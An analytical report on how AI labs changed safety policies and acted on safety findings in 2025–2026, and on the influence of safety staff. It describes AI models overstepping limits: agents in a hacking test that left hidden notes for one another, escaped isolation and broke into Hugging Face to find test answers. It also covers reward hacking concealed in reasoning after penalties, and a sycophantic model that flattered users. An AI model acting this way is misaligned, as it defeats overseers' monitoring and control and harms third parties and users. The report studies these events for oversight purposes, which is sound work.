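| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
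| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Trust can request outside review | None announced |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Weapons as harmful as COVID-19 count, instead of only far worse ones | A model must substitute for scarce experts, not just help significantly |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report | Fewer employees are guaranteed the full report |

In 2024, Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by doubling its testing interval from three months to six. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and argued that the three-month deadline encouraged rushed work. The company reported the delay itself, and few people would think that three days had endangered anyone.

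The July 2026 version also changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under Version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress into one. Under the newer version, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the overall pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI.

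Suppose progress would fall to half its former speed without AI, but AI keeps it at the former speed. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is a reason to expect progress to stay steady. Someone who worries that humans won't be able to check research done mostly by AI would want an earlier warning. The threshold also affects oversight, since only models that cross it can trigger a compulsory outside review of a heavily redacted report.

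This wording soon mattered. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Anthropic had activated part of its policy by the time its shares began trading.

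Non-binding targets have also produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method for defeating the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for weaknesses in return for rewards. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, but it had chosen a target it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

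### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical", and allowed itself to release a "High" model with sufficient safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger and added the clause on adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a risky system.

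OpenAI argued that the framework should focus on dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules on model behavior and political campaigning. One reason for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can use an equally capable model with none. OpenAI also set a stricter condition than Anthropic had in 2024. It requires that a rival has released the dangerous system, whereas Anthropic required only that a rival was about to pass a threshold.

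Critics feared that a careless release by one company could lead several others to lower their standards in turn. To prevent this, OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and not to meaningfully increase overall risk, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept those promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those trained further for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes.

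Competition was intense at the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, and OpenAI launched its o3 model a day after publishing the new framework. But the evaluations don't fit the critics' explanation neatly. OpenAI had rated recent models "medium" for both persuasion and biological weapons, the highest rating the old framework allowed for release. It dropped persuasion but kept biology, even though it had warned in February that its models were close to the next level in biology. A company that only wanted to escape rules that were about to restrict it would have wanted to drop both. Restricting persuasion might have cost OpenAI more revenue, however, since customers pay for chatbots that write convincingly.

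### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage. Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. On February 4, 2025, it removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

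Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on aims that include national security. This is another version of the argument about pausing alone, which here holds that if Google refuses to work on weapons, other suppliers will still build them, and democratic armed forces may end up with worse or less carefully designed systems.

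Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned clear limits and that voluntary principles could not replace binding law. The new wording is also much harder to check because it depends on what international law permits, which people disagree about. Under the old wording, anyone could in principle check whether Google was building a weapon.

Competition and outside pressure explain Google's change to its AI weapons rule better than any technical argument. Donald Trump had taken office two weeks earlier and revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Anthropic and Meta were also offering models to US defense agencies, so Google's pledge had become a disadvantage against its rivals. Google didn't claim that a new finding had made AI weapons safer, or that it had been unable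 to apply the old rule.

On the same day, Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended levels of security for dangerous models and described how to deal with models that deceive their developers. Later versions tightened some rules further, although the company disclosed less about who decides. Rules against deception don't turn away customers, as a pledge on weapons does, because no customer wants a model that deceives its developers. But Google DeepMind warned in the February version that it might not adopt the safeguards unless others did the same.

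### Slowing down without an agreement

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks, after their models had taken unauthorized actions against real systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The pauses show that short delays were possible despite the race. They are weaker evidence that a company can pause alone, because the two main competitors stopped at roughly the same time and both had embarrassing incidents to explain.

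Anthropic's delay that autumn is a better test. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its policy didn't require the delay, although since April it had included a statement that Anthropic might pause for other reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently thinks a company can accept a six-week delay but not an indefinite stop. Nobody knows yet how far the delay will set Anthropic back, or whether any rival will follow.

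On November 30 Anthropic also adopted a rule requiring it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the rule inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's recommendation. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could continue the research with its older models. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

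Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June, Amodei wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company also wanted the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI responded differently to the same problem, arguing that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up.

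These appeals make it more likely that Anthropic believes its argument about pausing alone, because a company that used competition only as an excuse would have little reason to ask for laws that would also bind it. They aren't conclusive, since a company near the front may also benefit from rules that slow its rivals. Adler, who welcomed the summer pauses, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company deciding for itself.

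## When does a safety finding change what is trained or released?

In the fights over Altman's job and OpenAI's ownership, nobody produced a test result showing that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Even the GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether a review was needed, not what it would find. But companies do sometimes find that a model is too dangerous to release, and in 2026 Anthropic did not release its most capable model to the general public because of such a finding.

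### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available. The model could find and exploit software security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted maintainers of important software to have time to fix its flaws first.

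Anthropic therefore offered the model only through a program described in *Project Glasswing*. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it for defensive security work. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

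The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it counted them at its own selling price. That price was $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes, so $100 million would buy 800 billion written tokens. The larger cost was the revenue Anthropic gave up by not selling its best model to everyone else, and outsiders don't know how much that was.

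A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the test results did determine Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers only two months earlier, under the same leaders and with the same competition from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview was also a general-purpose model, and it broadly outperformed Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which would normally be a reason to sell it. The most obvious reason for treating the two models differently was that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking.

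Other explanations fit less well. A shortage of computing power might also lead a company to restrict a large new model, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic limited its partners to security work. According to Axios, the announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models, so the government's main intervention seems to have followed Anthropic's decision rather than caused it.

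Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales, but it also brought publicity and gave some of the world's largest technology companies a reason to work with Anthropic. A major cyberattack carried out with Mythos would have been a disaster for Anthropic's business as well as for the public. The restriction is good evidence that a safety finding can change a release, but these business benefits make it weaker evidence that a company will act on a finding when it has nothing to gain.

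By early September, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 to ordinary customers, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one. Claude Mythos 5.1 remained available only to approved Glasswing customers and other vetted users. The finding therefore changed who could use the most capable hacking models and for what, though it may have mainly changed how long everyone else waited for a better model.

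### Google's rule on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. One common problem is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut that its developers didn't intend, such as finding the answers to a test. If developers penalize a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut, it may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

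Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. They illustrate the danger with a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

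Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 of them in its reasoning and hiding 11. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, mentioning about 80 and hiding about 46. The number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer who counted only the mentioned ones would think the problem had shrunk by about a tenth.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run. However, this run was small and unconnected with any production model, and Google had to infer many of the shortcuts from the solutions.

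It isn't clear that the finding changed Google's mind. Google analyzed an existing run to estimate the effect of such penalties, and it may already have had the rule. If so, the figures gave Google a better reason to keep it, which would help if a team under pressure to reduce cheating proposed dropping it. Google also gives up little by following the rule. It doesn't have to delay a product, and developers who can see a model cheating can build a more reliable one.

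OpenAI faced a related choice with its Astra model, though caution could have required it to give up more. Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual step-by-step sequence. The technique can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes the reaction, although *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* notes that nobody had reported seeing this problem in Astra. OpenAI went ahead. Dropping the technique would have meant giving up a way to make the model reason better, but OpenAI also had weaker evidence of harm than Google, so comparing the two cases can't show which factor mattered more.

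Google's rule doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Google's finding included numbers, but in April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the new version anyway and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

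The new version of GPT‑4o was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

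Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the staff said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm that malicious users might cause.

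OpenAI then gave the favorable data from users more weight than its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The data were not a fully independent check, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win users' approval would naturally get good ratings.

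OpenAI began the launch on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers raised a valid concern before the launch, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It reversed that decision only after far more people had used the model. OpenAI relied heavily on user reactions both times. Users' approval was a reason to launch, and their later feedback helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the model. By then, going back served both the company's commercial interest and users' safety, and the old version was ready to use.

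OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user data look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. These changes addressed a weakness in OpenAI's process for reviewing model behavior, which it admitted was less robust than its process for the dangers it tracked. OpenAI had just stopped tracking persuasion as one of those dangers and left it to its rules on model behavior.

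### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI designed those changes for product launches. In 2026 it faced warnings about models it was still training and testing, but didn't act on them forcefully enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents, which can use a computer and carry out many steps alone. Their isolated environment had no direct internet access, and they could get software only through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted. Most of the activity came from agents running an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold in a version with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

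OpenAI later set out the sequence in a technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | One team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
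| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Didn't detect the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the test, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models and announced this |
| July 25 | | Stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it |

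The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code to look for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found that it had rewarded the models for solving tasks by similar means, which had encouraged them to do so more often.

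The decision on June 27 is the hardest to explain as a conflict between safety and profit. The on-call staff had a concrete alert and knew that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. They could have stopped one test without delaying a product. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone arguing for the test to continue for commercial reasons. It does report that even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incidents, who could have ordered a broader response, didn't realize that the agents had a message board or understand what it meant.

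After the outage, OpenAI fixed the flaw that the agents had used, removed a shared password and resumed testing within two days. Cyert and March's idea of problemistic search would predict this response, a fix close to the problem that seemed good enough. The repairs blocked one way out but did not change the models' tendency to look for others.

OpenAI also had some warning from a separate incident in mid-June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, so the company probably stopped it. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident after the researchers had found it. Clark co-founded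 Anthropic, a competitor, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that the incident happened.

OpenAI responded much more strongly in July. Besides pausing some training, it paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its models, according to Altman's comments in The Standard. OpenAI (2026) accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". But the company had never intended to release the prototype, so it didn't lose a product by shutting the prototype down. Another unreleased model, which had regained administrator access on July 19, came from the same family as Astra. OpenAI described Astra as a distinct model with different training, and by early September was planning to release it soon. The incident clearly changed how OpenAI trained and tested models, but there is less evidence that it changed what the company released.

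OpenAI's most important new rule is that staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring finds signs of serious misbehavior and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required a good reason to continue. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though by then it knew what to look for.

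### Access for outside investigators

OpenAI first described the incident in a short post on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the company should share far more so that others could learn (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report later.

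The report is more credible because it contains details that embarrass OpenAI, such as the advice on June 27, but it is still a company's account of its own failure, written with help from lawyers. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, to assess how the models had behaved, and promised that both would publish their findings and the terms of their work.

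OpenAI had also committed to embedding outside safety auditors in the company. This could be more useful than a review after an accident, because an embedded auditor might have questioned the decision to continue in June. In October, three dismissed employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation, urged OpenAI to keep this commitment. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow what outside auditors could see (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

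OpenAI has since taken at least one step toward embedding auditors. In early December, the evaluation organization Apollo Research announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI" when it published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). How much such a pilot can achieve depends on whether the evaluators can see internal alerts as they happen and publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

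### What helped findings prevail

Evidence that others could check was more persuasive than a vague concern. Software makers could confirm that the flaws Mythos had found were real, while GPT-4o's testers could say only that the model felt wrong. But OpenAI's staff had specific evidence on June 27 and still let the test continue. Someone with the authority to act also has to understand the evidence. The hacking results were central to Anthropic's decision on how to release Mythos, but the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the most important warning until after the break-in.

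Immediate harm made OpenAI act faster. It withdrew GPT-4o four days after the launch began, but took almost eight weeks to stop the ExploitGym tests after the first reported sighting of the agents' notes. Companies don't always wait for an accident. Anthropic restricted Mythos before any known attack with the model. But Anthropic could point to real flaws in programs people were already using, which made the danger easier to picture than a forecast would have.

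It probably also helped that the remedies caused little disruption. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o within a day, and Google could follow its rule on reasoning without delaying a product. But stopping one test in June would have caused little disruption too, so this wasn't enough by itself. Anthropic accepted the highest commercial cost when it restricted Mythos, but it could still charge its partners and sell its other models. None of the three companies had to abandon its main product because of its findings.

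## How much power do safety researchers and other employees have?

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to study or reduce the risks of a company's models. They produce many of the findings that could delay a release, but at OpenAI and Anthropic more senior people decide how to respond to those findings. Safety staff who lose an argument can keep arguing, take the matter outside the company or resign. How well these options work depends on how much the company needs them.

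### Leaving, complaining and being hard to replace

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so the two can strengthen each other. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, whose unhappy customers moved their goods to trucks instead of pressing for better trains. Loyalty can delay this by making people stay and argue for longer.

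Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left in 2020, taking much of the resistance to a more commercial strategy with them. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it quickly became clear during the crisis of November 2023 that a vast majority of employees preferred working at a more traditional startup. But OpenAI had hired many people in between, and recruits attracted by its products could have changed what the majority wanted even if Amodei's group had stayed.

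*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), by David Hickson and four colleagues, explains why some departments have more power than others. A department gains power by coping with an uncertainty that matters to the rest of the organization, if few others could do the same job. It also needs to be central, which means that many departments depend on it or that the main work would soon stop without it. For example, in the French tobacco factories that the sociologist Michel Crozier studied, machine breakdowns were the one thing nobody could plan for. Only the maintenance workers could fix them, so those workers had far more power than their rank suggested.

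The same research group tested the theory in 1974 on 28 departments of seven manufacturing organizations. Coping with uncertainty mattered most to a department's power, followed by how quickly work would stop without the department. These were departments such as production and marketing, so the ranking may not apply to a research laboratory.

On this theory, safety staff have some sources of power but lack others. If OpenAI's safety researchers all stayed home tomorrow, ChatGPT would keep running. But OpenAI's own rules require test results and a report before a release, and laws now hold the company to its published framework, so somebody has to do this work. The theory also suggests that safety staff gain more influence by solving executives' problems than by bringing them new ones. An engineer who builds a filter that makes a release acceptable should therefore have more influence than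 a researcher who finds a new danger, even if the researcher's finding is more important.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to use over four years.

Cyert and March believed that leaders use policy promises like this one to hold a coalition together. The wording left room for argument. Twenty percent of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 would become a much smaller share as the company grew, falling below 7% if its total tripled. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get in any given year.

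Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune the same month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never got close to 20%. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team, so they probably included people who had lost the argument. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere.

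In August 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing power to safety work across the company. This resembles the original promise but is much easier to keep, because OpenAI can count tests and filters that its products need anyway. A team with its own allocation could have pursued research that product managers hadn't requested.

Other departures are harder to interpret than Leike's. Fortune (2024) listed eight more by August, including that of John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Schulman told colleagues that a lack of support for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in that research. Sutskever, who left at the same time as Leike, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

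But polite farewells were weak evidence at the time. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company or reveal the agreements themselves. Altman acknowledged the problem after it became public and promised to fix it. Such agreements make resigning less powerful, because when employees can't explain why they left, the company learns little and outsiders learn nothing.

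Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic. A resignation hurts a company more when it strengthens a rival, but their departures also left OpenAI with two fewer senior advocates for safety research in later disputes over computing power.

### Reorganizing the specialists

OpenAI has rearranged other specialist teams since then. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had set up in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and moved its seven employees to other teams (Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became "chief futurist".

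In August, another dispute arose over a more important team, the preparedness team, which assesses whether OpenAI's models pose catastrophic risks and designs ways to contain them. Its leadership had already changed several times. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 but had stepped down by the following spring to work as an intern on technical projects.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to that report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity, and OpenAI called the change streamlining before selling shares to the public. Nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the *Financial Times* did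 not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and the company said it had strong research leaders for each of the three dangers it tracks, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts agree about most of the arrangement but differ on whether people in separate groups under one head of safety are still a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain has it.

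Under Hickson's theory, the change could help or hurt safety staff. Specialists who work inside other teams may hear about problems earlier and become harder to ignore. But each group is smaller, and an executive who dislikes one group's advice no longer faces a united department. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff noticed parts of the agents' behavior, but OpenAI's incident leaders didn't grasp what that behavior meant. A company with that problem needs someone to piece together what staff notice, and whether Jain has the time and staff to do this matters more than the team's name.

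Two senior people who had worked on safety at OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke and David Robinson, also left in 2026. A senior person's influence often depends on years of working with the chief executive, and a successor with the same title doesn't inherit it. The departures alone don't show that either had lost an argument.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program on safety cases.

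OpenAI first said that the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the case involved confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). On October 9 the company added that it had acted after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also said that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers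 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied abandoning its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, in which each made a different argument.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him, without putting it in writing, that the company was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter argues that nobody had run such an investigation before, that OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

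Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so people can monitor it. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI told Wang that the reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

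All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about the less readable reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but OpenAI never asked them about it.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed which information left the company or who received it, so outsiders can't check its central claim. The researchers give more detail, but they chose what to include. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a written policy while doing what colleagues had always done. The policy that applied that summer would help settle the matter, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material.

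The timing fits either side's account. METR published its report in late August, and The Information's article appeared on September 1. The company might have found other violations while searching staff communications for a leaker, or it might have resented outside scrutiny and waited until the investigation was over to act. Wang's case fits the second explanation least well because neither side connects her email access with METR, though the company could have used that access as a pretext for removing her.

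Whoever is right about their conduct, the researchers' specialist knowledge did little to protect them from dismissal. Korbak had been trying to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and it seems that working on such an open question should make an employee valuable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly shared the researchers' worry, calling the readability of models' reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". But OpenAI did not need to solve this problem to launch its next product, and other employees could take over the work. The researchers' contacts outside the company, which gave them some of their influence, also became a reason to distrust them.

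The researchers warned that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. If OpenAI is right that the policies were clear, employees who follow them should have little to fear, but they would still need to know what is allowed. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which the company could do without admitting fault.

### Safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

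Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of how they thought AI should develop, so safety staff there have natural allies among the company's leaders. Holden Karnofsky's role in rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much influence someone worried about catastrophic risk can have there. It also shows the limits of that influence, because he used it to remove a commitment he thought the company couldn't keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but inadequate.

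The most prominent dissenter in 2026, Jacob Coxon, was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He quit Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His resignation letter received more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, then asked him to testify on October 5, while the council considered several AI bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

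People called Coxon a whistleblower, but his best-known warning was about the race among AI companies in general. Because it was so general, it was easier to publish than details of a particular model, and harder for Anthropic to correct. His resignation had a clearer effect on politicians than on Anthropic. No public evidence connects his warning to the company's decision that autumn to delay its next big training run.

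Two safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, also left that September. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both moved into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. They may be freer to publish there, but their former employers lose less than if a rival had hired them.

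Kim (2026), a writer for the newsletter Tech Brew, had already doubted in February that employees would slow AI down by posting vague worries when they quit. Coxon's letter is evidence against the broadest version of that doubt, but it got a hundred million views, and few researchers who resign can expect anything like that.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November may change who has influence inside the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension among true believers in the company's mission, people hoping to profit from the listing, and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI). It also reports that Anthropic is losing allies who helped build it. Valuable shares can give employees a reason to stay silent, but employees who have sold theirs can afford to resign.

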